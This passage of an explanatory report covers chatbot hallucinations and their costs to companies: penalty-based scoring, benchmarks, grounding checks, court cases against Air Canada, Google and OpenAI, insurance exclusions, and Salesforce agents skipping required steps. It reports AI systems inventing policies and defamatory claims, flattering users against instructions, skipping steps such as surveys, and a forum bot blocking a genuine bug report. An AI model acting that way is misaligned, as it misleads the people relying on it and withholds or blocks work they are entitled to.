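p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. Multiplying this by (1 − t) leaves p − t, so answering pays only when p is greater than t.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 20% confidence | At 60% | At 80% | At 95% |
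|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

(The September 2025 version of the paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's plain-language companion to the paper, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model scores two points higher on accuracy alone, but with a penalty of 1 point per error, the older model would score −51 out of 100 and the newer one −4.

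Kalai and colleagues doubt that extra hallucination tests will solve the problem, because developers compete on the main benchmarks. They want the penalties added to those benchmarks. *Nature* published the argument in 2026.

A company can apply the same scoring to its own test questions without waiting for the benchmarks to change. If one invented policy does as much harm as nine correct answers do good, the bot should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. Writing that threshold into the system prompt is less dependable, because agents' reported confidence in the Princeton study often did little to distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

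### How often current models hallucinate

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests models' factual recall in business, law, health, software and other fields. The main score ranges from −100 to 100 and in effect deducts a point for each wrong answer, so a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. When the test launched in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), leaves out the questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 on it at its maximum effort setting.

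The firm separately reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, including those it declined or answered only in part. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, but its score of 67 implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong. That is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right, so when it failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer more often than it declined or answered in part.

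A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, has the third-lowest rate at 8%. This supports a point in OpenAI's post that it may be easier for a small model to identify what it can't answer. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one with a little knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

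Which model is better for a support desk depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a cautious model answers 50 questions in 100 correctly, gets 2 wrong and declines 48, which gives it a hallucination rate of 4%. With a penalty of 1, it scores 48 against Claude Fable 5.2's 67. With a penalty of 9, it scores 32 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores −29. (A model that had been told about the higher penalty might decline more often and do better than this.)

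Other 2026 benchmarks test different tasks and count errors differently, so their rates aren't comparable with these or with each other.

*HalluHard* (2026) uses 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding, each with two follow-up questions from a simulated user. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search hallucinated in 38.2%, according to The Decoder. Newer models have since replaced both. The tested models tended to decline questions about things the researchers had made up. They did worse on obscure but real topics, where, according to *HalluHard*, they filled in missing specifics with the most likely details.

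*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested how often five models invent software packages, using about 40,000 responses from each. Between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they mentioned didn't exist. The best model in a comparable 2024 study had a rate of 3.59%, so the best result had not improved in two years. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of the five but the smallest share of responses containing an invented package (2.15%), mainly because it refused almost a third of the requests.

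### Answering from documents

None of these tests covers the login rules of one small company. The company itself has that information and can supply it when a customer asks. A support system built this way works in four steps:

1. Software retrieves the passages from the company's policy pages that match the customer's question.
2. The model drafts an answer from those passages.
3. A grounding check compares each claim in the draft with the passages.
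4. If the passages support every claim, the software sends the answer. If they don't, it holds the draft and passes the case to a person.

The first two steps help but aren't enough. Tamber et al. (2025) report that models frequently add unsupported or contradictory statements even when they are given the relevant documents. The third step is meant to catch these statements. The checker is usually another trained model, such as the one the software company Vectara describes in *HHEM 2.1*. Unlike a content classifier, which looks for harmful or forbidden text, the checker needs the source passages.

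If Anysphere had run the logout question through such a system, the search might have returned pages about subscriptions and logging in, but none that mentioned a device limit. The model might still have drafted Sam's email, but the check would have found no passage supporting "one device per subscription". The software would then have held the email, and a person would have replied to the customer, perhaps a day later.

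That is the best result the system could have produced. A grounding check can only block false explanations, and the correct one wasn't in any policy page because the logouts came from a bug that the company hadn't yet diagnosed.

### Where the check can fail

*HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, August 2026) used 204 questions to measure whether models make up a figure that is missing from a long document. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, never did. GPT-5.5 avoided it 98.1% of the time, GLM-5.1 87.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. If one of the lower-scoring models drafted the replies, the checker would still have many inventions to catch.

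The search can also miss a page that does exist. The checker may then produce a false positive by rejecting a correct answer that no retrieved page supports.

Outdated pages are more dangerous, because the check then approves the error. If Cursor had once had a one-device limit and nobody had deleted the help page about it, Sam's false email would have matched the page and passed the check. A grounding check tests whether a document supports an answer, so it can't correct the document. Somebody at the company has to be responsible for dating the policy pages, removing old ones and keeping the rest current.

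Conflicting pages cause a similar problem. If one page allows one device and another allows any number, the chatbot can find support for either answer, and which one the customer gets depends on which page the search ranks first. The company can prioritize one collection over another, such as the terms of service over blog posts. It can also have the software send a case to a person when the retrieved passages conflict.

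Old support emails need particular care. If Anysphere had added its past replies to the searchable collection, Sam's email would have supported the one-device rule, and a false answer to the next customer would have passed the check. Earlier messages in the conversation need the same care. A checker that counts them as evidence may accept a rule merely because the customer or the bot has already mentioned it.

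Even with perfect documents, the checker makes mistakes. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++* lists a March 2026 comparison of five checkers. Every answer that Vectara's checker flagged did contain a hallucination (100% precision), but it flagged only 26.9% of the hallucinated answers (its recall). A newer method called RT4CHART caught 71.8% of them, with a precision of 84.5%. The other three each caught less than a quarter.

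Suppose a support bot drafts 1,000 answers and 50 of them contain something unsupported. At those recall rates, Vectara's checker would stop about 13 of the 50, and RT4CHART would stop about 36. Results at a real support desk might be better or worse. An entirely invented rule may be easier to catch than one wrong detail in a long answer. Precision is likely to fall, because correct answers usually far outnumber bad ones, which creates more chances for false alarms. A company should measure recall and precision on its own past cases before it relies on a checker.

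For a few important rules, the company can have the software insert approved wording instead of letting the model write its own. The software may still pick the wrong rule for a question, but it can't make up a new one.

The fourth step, passing cases to a person, works only if that person can find the answer. Plushcap's *How technical support at Cursor uses Cursor* summarises the company's own account of its support work, in which engineers start from the product's code and bring in logs, databases and past conversations. A question like the one about the logouts needs that kind of investigation.

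Handing cases over too readily also causes problems. A bot on Cursor's public forum responds to login problems by telling users to email the support team, because the forum's staff can't access the login systems. In a thread titled *Cursor Mod-bot overbearing*, a user complains that the bot keeps blocking a genuine bug report.

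## Who pays for a chatbot's error: Air Canada and later rulings

Anysphere refunded the customer who had received Sam's email. In an earlier dispute over a chatbot's false rule, Air Canada refused to pay, and the customer took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The tribunal handles claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars online, according to Alexander Holburn's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. It ruled against the airline in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

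### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people who travel because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could still get the lower fare by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

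The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page on the same website with the opposite rule. According to the page, the airline did not accept bereavement requests after the trip.

Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto that day for $794.98 and a return ticket five days later for $845.38 (all amounts in Canadian dollars). Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee estimated the bereavement fare at about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee said whether a customer could claim that fare afterwards.

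Moffatt applied for the refund on November 17, well within the 90 days, and exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, an employee admitted that it contained "misleading words". The employee pointed out the link to the correct page and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused the refund.

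### Why the airline's defences failed

Moffatt had no lawyer and never named a legal claim. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the tribunal, treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation, which can arise when a seller fails to take reasonable care to ensure its statements are accurate. The claim has five elements, and Moffatt had to show that each was more likely true than not.

| Element | What Rivers found |
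|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care. | It did, because it was selling a service to a consumer. |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. | The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own web page. |
| Air Canada made the statement negligently. | The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on it. | A customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is right and another is wrong. |
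| The reliance caused a loss. | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare. |

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers summarised this as a suggestion that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and called it "a remarkable submission". The decision doesn't quote the airline as saying this. Rivers answered that the chatbot was just a part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website.

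The law doesn't treat a chatbot as a person, so a customer can't sue one. In July 2026, Delaware officials proposed a legal form that would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously (Claims Journal, 2026). Even under this proposal, the firm would have the legal status, not the chatbot.

Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

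Air Canada's third defence relied on the terms of its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets. The airline described those terms but did not supply them, so Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defence. Air Canada also mentioned a $200 coupon it had offered Moffatt as a goodwill gesture. Moffatt said they had not accepted the coupon, and the airline had no evidence that they had.

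### How the tribunal reached $650.88

Moffatt was entitled to be in the position they would have been in without the false statement, so Rivers compared the price paid with the price of two bereavement tickets. The only evidence of the bereavement fare was the $380 from the phone call, which Rivers accepted because Air Canada knew its own fares and offered no other figure. Taxes and airport charges were extra.

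Rivers calculated that Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 and should have paid $979.48, and awarded the difference of $650.88 in damages. Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the total to $812.02.

Both figures in that subtraction are wrong by $10. The two tickets cost $1,640.36 together, and the fares, charges and taxes listed for the bereavement tickets add up to $969.48, so the damages should have been $670.88.

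The award was small, but a chatbot that consistently misstates a rule will misinform every customer who asks about it. If 1,000 customers had each lost $650.88 in the same way, the airline would have owed them about $650,000.

### What the decision leaves open

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the decision does not establish whether it was a language model. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the chatbot could have been an older, scripted kind that repeated a sentence written by an employee. The type of chatbot made no difference to Rivers, who held that a company is equally responsible for a static page and a chatbot.

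The decision also came from a small-claims tribunal, so it doesn't bind other courts, though judges may find its reasoning persuasive. A better-prepared company might have done better than Air Canada, which was represented by an employee, didn't submit the contract it relied on and gave no reason for its main argument.

Such a company would probably concentrate on the third element, negligence. The tribunal required reasonable care, which is less than a guarantee that every answer is right. Air Canada didn't explain how it had tested the chatbot or kept it up to date, so the decision doesn't show how much care would be enough. A company with test results, dated policy pages and a log of its grounding checks would at least have some evidence of care. A check against the page the chatbot itself linked to would have had a good chance of catching Air Canada's error.

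It is also unclear whether a contract term could have protected the airline. Rivers rejected the defence because the text was missing from the evidence, so he did not have to decide whether a disclaimer in a tariff can override what a chatbot tells a customer before the purchase.

### Google's summaries in the German courts

Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about the airline's own fares. A model can also make false statements about other people and companies, who may never have used it. Several lawsuits over such statements involve Google, which places AI-written summaries called AI Overviews above its ordinary search results.

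In January 2026 someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publishing house and the German word for "scam", which autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It linked the publisher to unrelated companies and accused it of luring customers into unwanted subscriptions. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

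Munich Regional Court I (2026) granted most of the injunction that the publisher and a subsidiary requested. The judgment is dated May 28, although *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) gives the date as June 12. The injunction bars Google from repeating the listed claims and allows a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

German courts have for years treated search engine operators as indirect contributors to what their search engines display. An operator becomes liable only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation, because it can't check the whole web and people need search engines to find things on it. Google asked for the same treatment for its overviews, but the Munich judges refused and held that the overviews were Google's own statements.

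The judges pointed out that the overviews summarised the search results in new words and a structure that none of the sources used, and ended with advice on what to do. Above all, the overviews contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. If Google were not responsible for those claims, the publisher would have had nobody to sue, since the owners of the linked pages had never made them. They added that people can use the internet well without AI Overviews.

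Google also couldn't argue that checking was impossible. The court wrote that Google could compare each overview with the web pages it was based on, automatically if necessary, and cited this as a reason for holding the company responsible. A support desk might use essentially the same grounding check.

The legal basis differs from that of the Air Canada case. This kind of injunction does not depend on fault, so Google could not have avoided it by showing that it had been careful. However, the court ordered Google to stop making the statements and did not award damages.

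Google told the court that the disputed text no longer appeared after a machine-learning revision. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court replied that nobody could reliably rule out the text's return with the algorithms in use. A company under such an order therefore can't rely on its model having stopped making the claim. It would be safer with a control outside the model, such as a filter that withholds any answer containing both the publisher's name and the word "scam". That filter would also block harmless answers, such as a warning not to confuse the publisher with a scam company.

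The publishers didn't win everything. The court refused to ban a claim about a debt-collection agency, because the publishers had not shown it to be false and it wasn't damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google. The court also left open whether the operator's duty to check an overview begins only after a complaint. The answer would not have changed the result, because the publishers had complained.

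Other German courts have reached different results. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted that a false overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the case because the overview was not false. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) compares the Munich judgment with one issued days later by the Regional Court of Berlin II. The Berlin court treated AI Overviews as another form of search result, for which Google has only limited, indirect liability, though the dispute arose in a different context. Google has said it will appeal the Munich ruling and called the case one of "specific and narrow errors", according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*.

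The appeal matters less to an ordinary company than to Google. A bot that describes a shop's own returns policy isn't passing on other people's web pages, so the shop would struggle to claim a search engine's protection even if Google wins. But the Munich judges also relied on Google's control of its algorithms, and a shop that rents a model has no such control. The judges had no reason to consider how to treat such a shop.

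### When a warning to users helps

Many chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. Such notices helped OpenAI win *Walters v. OpenAI* in a court in the US state of Georgia in May 2025.

The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a fictitious summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *AI One Year On*). Walters, who had no connection to any such accusation, sued OpenAI for defamation.

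The court ruled for OpenAI before trial, on three separate grounds.

Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if readers could have "reasonably understood [it] as describing actual facts about the plaintiff", according to the test quoted in Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). The court considered a reasonable reader in Riehl's position. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, had seen the warnings, and knew that the lawsuit was more recent than the data in the version he was using. Within about 90 minutes, he established that the accusation was false.

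The second ground was that OpenAI had not been at fault. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a product that OpenAI knew would hallucinate. The court answered that this would make a developer liable for every mistake however careful it was, which is strict liability, not negligence. An expert for OpenAI described its efforts against hallucination as industry-leading, and Walters offered no evidence to the contrary. He also failed to prove "actual malice", which he had to do because he was a public figure. Actual malice means that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

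Finally, Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damages.

In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2025) considers the case so weak that it offers only limited guidance. He points out that if general warnings were always enough, lawsuits of this kind would be over. He also doubts that the comparison with industry standards will help every company equally, because OpenAI more or less sets those standards and will usually meet them, while a smaller company with fewer resources might not.

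A shop could rely on *Walters* only if its customers resembled Riehl, and most don't. A journalist who doubts a summary can look up the court file, but a customer who asks a shop's bot about returns is already consulting the shop and may have no better source. Rivers found it reasonable for Moffatt to trust the chatbot's answer even though Moffatt had a link to the correct rule.

Google made a similar argument in Munich, saying that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges rejected it and compared the overview to a newspaper headline. A newspaper can be liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it, because some people read only the front page. The overview was complete in itself and contained no sign that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link anyway.

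A warning is most likely to protect the company when the user has reason to doubt the answer and a way to check it. A small disclaimer beneath a support bot that the company presents as reliable is weak protection.

### What changes after a complaint

The Georgia court found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that ChatGPT would give Riehl a false answer. In a more recent American case, the plaintiff says he repeatedly told the company that its chatbot was giving false answers.

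Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's chatbots falsely connected him to a white supremacist in 2023, and he complained publicly to the company on X. A Google employee contacted him and tried to help, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had not succeeded and had handed in her resignation. Starbuck's lawsuit says that Google's legal department received written notices on July 31 and August 12, 2025. He is suing over 22 later statements, the first of them from August 14. They include invented claims about sexual assault, a criminal record and a shooting, and Google does not argue that any of them are true.

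On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court denied Google's motion to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). The ruling means only that Google has to defend the suit. At this stage, a Delaware judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether he could possibly win, not whether he probably would. Google had agreed, for the purposes of its motion, that an AI system's output can be defamatory, so Adams didn't decide that question.

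Actual malice is difficult to apply to a language model. A plaintiff must show that the particular people responsible for a publication, such as a newspaper article's reporter or editor, knew it was false or were reckless about whether it was. Nobody at Google wrote or read the sentences about Starbuck before its chatbot produced them. A complaint to the company can fill this gap, because somebody there may then know about the false statement and fail to act. Adams held that the notices might have reached the people who police the model's output, and that Starbuck may use the next stage of the case to find out.

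Starbuck also relies on the chatbot's statements about itself. He says its responses included admissions of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and of giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck calls the chatbot a habitual liar but asks the court to believe these statements. Adams called the theory sensational but would not rule it out before any evidence was available.

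*Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines this theory of malice, the most unusual part of the suit and a technically doubtful one. A model's weights hold no record of its conversations with other users. Unless Google had connected the chatbot to its usage logs, the chatbot could not count the people who saw a statement, and an exact number with no source is the kind of detail that models invent.

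Google argued that its warnings protected it here too, and cited *Walters*. Adams distinguished that case because the court had ruled after evidence had been collected about which warnings Riehl saw. In Delaware, nobody had yet shown what the warnings said, how prominent they were or whether the people who read about Starbuck saw them. Delaware law also doesn't require a reader to have believed the statement. The effect of the warnings is therefore still undecided.

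The Munich publishers had trouble complaining as well. They emailed Google a lawyer's letter, and Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address. They then used the online form the reply recommended. Eight days after the letter, a search still produced a similar overview. Two weeks after that, Google asked for more information.

A company can learn from both cases before they are decided. It needs an address where complaints reach a person who can act on them. That person needs a way to stop a known false statement quickly, such as adding an output filter, correcting a document or switching the feature off. The company should also keep a record of the complaint and its response, though that record can be used against it if it does nothing.

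### Contracts, insurance and regulators

A company that has to pay for its chatbot's error may be able to recover the money from the vendor that supplied the model, depending on their contract. Software vendors commonly limit their liability, often to the fees the customer has paid over some period. Suppose a shop pays $500 a month for a model, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to the last 12 months' fees. If the chatbot invents a returns policy that costs the shop $100,000, the shop can recover at most $6,000, and only if the vendor is liable at all. The shop's customers haven't signed that contract, so the limit doesn't reduce what the shop owes them.

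A company may expect its insurance to cover the rest. In the United States, many businesses carry commercial general liability insurance, and insurers base much of it on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In these policies, Coverage A is for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B is for "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel and slander. Since January 2026, ISO has offered insurers three optional forms that exclude claims arising from generative AI.

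| Form | Where it applies | What it excludes if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability, coverages A and B | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability, coverage B only | Personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Separate policies for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

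Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes CG 40 47 as the broadest of the three exclusions. The text of CG 40 48, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), is one page long. It adds a single exclusion, for personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative artificial intelligence, and defines the term. CG 35 08, also from the Insurance Services Office, uses the same structure for physical harm.

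Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* quotes the definition as covering any machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. That clearly includes a support bot built on a language model, but it does not include a scripted chatbot, which isn't trained on data. The tribunal's decision did not depend on whether Air Canada's bot was a language model, but whether an insurer pays under one of these forms could.

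The forms would affect the cases in this section differently. An American company that faced a defamation suit like Starbuck's would normally rely on coverage B, but either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 would remove that coverage. A customer who overpaid for a flight has a purely financial loss, which general liability insurance usually doesn't cover even without these forms. To insure against claims for such losses, a company would need something like errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in the services it provides.

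Such policies can still cover some AI losses, according to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026). Cyber or errors-and-omissions cover may apply to privacy claims, and cyber or property cover may apply when a failed logistics system interrupts business. But insurers are adding exclusions to other policies too. Haynes Boone, a law firm that advises policyholders, quotes one from a real policy that excludes claims and defence costs "in any way involving" the insured company's actual or alleged use of generative AI. Read literally, this could exclude a claim over an error in a letter that an employee wrote and sent but had first drafted with a chatbot, even if the chatbot had nothing to do with the error.

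Insurers don't have to use the ISO forms, so the forms' existence doesn't show how many policies contain them. But Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she increasingly sees insurers asking state regulators for permission to use the forms (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

Regulators can also add to a company's costs. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) lists them with courts and insurers among those "sending businesses the bill" for chatbots' invented answers. The European Union's AI Act lets people complain to a market surveillance authority about an AI system. The Munich court noted that this right is in addition to ordinary civil claims, so a company could face both a regulator and a lawsuit over the same false answer.

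Haynes Boone advises that exclusions are negotiable. A company has the most room to negotiate before it signs or renews a policy, and should read the AI wording in every policy it holds, since one may cover a claim that another does not. It can ask the insurer to narrow "in any way involving" to losses that the AI's output caused, or to restore cover for a particular use such as customer support. The insurer may well want to know how the company tests its bot and who reviews its answers, so records that could help show reasonable care in court may also be useful in the negotiation.

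## A customer-service agent that skipped steps (Salesforce and Vivint)

Vivint, an American home-security company, instructed an AI agent to send a satisfaction survey at the end of every customer interaction, but the agent sometimes didn't send one, and nobody has publicly explained why. This failure differs from those at Cursor and Air Canada, where chatbots gave customers false information.

Vivint built the agent with Agentforce, a product of the business-software company Salesforce. The Information reported the problem in a December 2025 article about Salesforce executives' declining trust in language models. According to Wallstreetcn's summary of that article, *"Illusions" affect "reliability"! Salesforce executives say "trust in large models has declined"* (2025), the marketing executive Sanjna Parulekar said she and her colleagues had all been more confident in the models a year earlier.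 Muralidhar Krishnaprasad, Agentforce's chief technology officer, said models start omitting instructions when given more than eight.

A missing survey does little harm, but an agent that skips one can also skip more important steps such as an identity check, and Vivint serves about 2.5 million customers.

### Why an agent can skip an instruction

A system prompt only makes the wanted behaviour more likely. Suppose a Vivint customer writes "It's working now, thanks!" The instruction about surveys makes the model more likely to request the survey tool, but a friendly goodbye is also a very probable reply, and the model may write only that and end the conversation without a survey. Salesforce warns in a guide for software architects that an instruction to "always run" an action is only a suggestion to the model.

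The model also has to recognise that the conversation is ending. It runs only when the software sends it new text, so if the customer closes the chat window, the model may never send the survey.

Skipped steps are hard to notice. A permission limit can block a €500 refund because the model has to request the refund first. When the model skips a survey, it makes no request, so there is nothing to block and the transcript looks like an ordinary conversation. To find the problem, a company has to compare the number of surveys sent with the number of conversations that ended.

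Companies often respond by adding capital letters and exclamation marks to the prompt. ByteByteGo's *What Salesforce Learned from 20,000 Enterprise Agent Deployments*, an interview with Salesforce's John Kucera, lists this "prompting harder" as a common mistake because it doesn't work reliably. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compared two versions of a GPT-4o agent that led people through reflection activities. The first prompt mildly cautioned the agent against praising users, and it praised them in 84% of its turns. With a more strongly worded prompt, it still did so in 52%, and some of the drop may be due to a different group of users. Only one of the prompts told the agent to challenge users, and that instruction made no difference.

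### Eight instructions at 98% each

Suppose an agent has eight instructions and follows each one 98% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that it follows all eight in a conversation is

0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85

So about 15 conversations in 100 contain at least one failure, although the agent seems to follow each instruction almost perfectly when the company tests them one at a time. To follow all eight instructions in 99% of conversations, the agent would have to follow each one about 99.9% of the time.

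Failures may cluster, because a long or confusing conversation can cause several at once. Eight instructions that each fail 2% of the time produce an average of 16 failures per 100 conversations, however they are spread. The number of error-free conversations per 100 ranges from 84, if no two failures occur in the same conversation, to 98, if all eight instructions always fail together.

A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose the agent follows every instruction in 95 conversations out of 100, but in the other 5 the customer keeps changing the subject and the agent follows each instruction only 60% of the time. It still follows 98% of instructions on average, and about 95 conversations in 100 are free of errors.

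An agent whose failures cluster in certain kinds of conversation is easier to manage, like the agent that always fails the same 10 tasks, because the company can send those kinds of conversation to a person. But each bad conversation may be worse. An agent that skips both the identity check and the final confirmation could change a stranger's account. A company therefore needs to score whole conversations as well as individual instructions.

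### What happens as instructions multiply

The calculation assumes that an instruction is as easy to follow in a long list as in a short one. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested this by asking five models to write short essays while following 10 to 160 rules at once, such as using a certain word or ending with an exact sentence. A program checked every rule. The table gives the share of essays that followed all of them, for three of the models. The last column shows how Claude Sonnet 5 would have scored if its failures had been independent and each rule had stayed as easy to follow as in the 10-rule test.

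| Rules | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 5, if rules stayed as easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 92% | 94% | 94% |
| 20 | 59% | 83% | 75% | 88% |
| 40 | 12% | 31% | 24% | 77% |
| 80 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 60% |

Claude Sonnet 5 did much worse than the figure in the last column, so adding rules made it worse at following each one. Putting the rules in the system prompt was not generally better than putting them in the user's message. With 160 rules, Claude Haiku 4.5 did better when the rules were in the user's message, Gemini 3.5 Flash did better when they were in the system prompt, and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference.

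A company that uses another model to check for skipped instructions may underestimate the problem. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten instructions at once. With ten, 21% of the answers followed every instruction when checked by a program, but GPT-4o, acting as the judge, passed 66%.

The limit depends on the task as well as the model, so eight is not a fixed number. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, lists of rules for replacing one word with another. It could handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing.

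Newer models can also be very reliable on short, clear tasks. In *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026), Xu and Wu had GPT-5.6 do 14 office jobs, such as coding invoices and processing refunds, with the rules in the system prompt. Each job included one item that the agent could complete only by using a forbidden tool. The model followed the rules in all 840 runs. The agents worked through short queues with no customer interrupting them, which makes their job easier than that of Vivint's agent. Coding agents, which often work under many rules, still break some of them. In *Harness-IF* (2026), the best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, followed 85.9% of the rules. All 12 did worse on rules that went against their usual behaviour.

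### Drift within a conversation

An agent can follow an instruction at the start of a conversation and lose track of it later, which Salesforce calls drift. In *Agentforce's Agent Graph*, Phil Mui, who led Salesforce's engineering work on the problem, gives the example of a home builder's agent helping a customer fill out an inquiry form. When the customer asks about the weather in Austin, the agent answers but may not return to the form. Mui says Salesforce's most sophisticated customers were struggling with drift.

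Salesforce attributes part of the problem to the limited amount of text a model can take in. As a conversation grows, new messages and retrieved documents crowd out what came earlier.

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately 11 models, most of them small or mid-sized, followed instructions over simulated conversations of 50 turns. When the user gave one instruction at the start, accuracy fell by 26% on average by the last turn. When the user gave three instructions one after another, accuracy fell by 63% on average, and by 40% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. When the user replaced an instruction with a new one, accuracy returned to roughly its starting level, then declined again.

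Models therefore seem more likely to follow recent instructions. Kutomanov describes an earlier experiment in which repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share that models followed by 22 percentage points. A company can easily add such a reminder, but models may still not follow every requirement.

### Moving the steps into code

Salesforce's own remedy is Agent Script, a language for writing fixed logic and prompts in the same file. It became generally available in February 2026. In the earlier version of Agentforce, the model made every decision from the customer's latest message, and the software kept no record of which steps the agent had completed. Now the software saves the agent's place in the workflow, calls the model only at steps that contain a prompt, and runs ordinary code for the rest.

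Salesforce's guide illustrates this with a bank transfer:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| What the customer is asking for | Model |
| Whether both account numbers and a valid amount are present | Code |
| How to ask for a missing detail | Model |
| Whether the amount is within the limit and the balance is sufficient | Code |
| Whether the transfer tool is available | Code |
| How to explain a refusal and discuss the options | Model |

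The software doesn't give the model the transfer tool until every check has passed, so no message from the customer can make the model use it too early. The saved record also helps with drift. If the customer asks about the weather halfway through, the software still has the account numbers and a record of which check comes next.

This works only if code decides whether the checks have passed. If the company lets the model set that variable, the outcome again depends on the model.

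### The survey step, written both ways

As an instruction, the survey step might read:

> At the end of every conversation, send the customer the satisfaction survey.

The model has to notice that the conversation has ended, remember the instruction and request the survey tool before it says goodbye. It can fail at any of these points.

Vivint and Salesforce fixed the problem with what The Information called "deterministic triggers", though the public accounts don't describe their design. Krishnaprasad compares the approach to triggers in a database, which run fixed code before or after a change to the data, according to Keenan, in *What the "Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs" crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy*. A trigger on the closing of a support case could look like this:

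```
when a case changes to "closed":
    if survey_sent is false:
        send the survey
        set survey_sent to true
```

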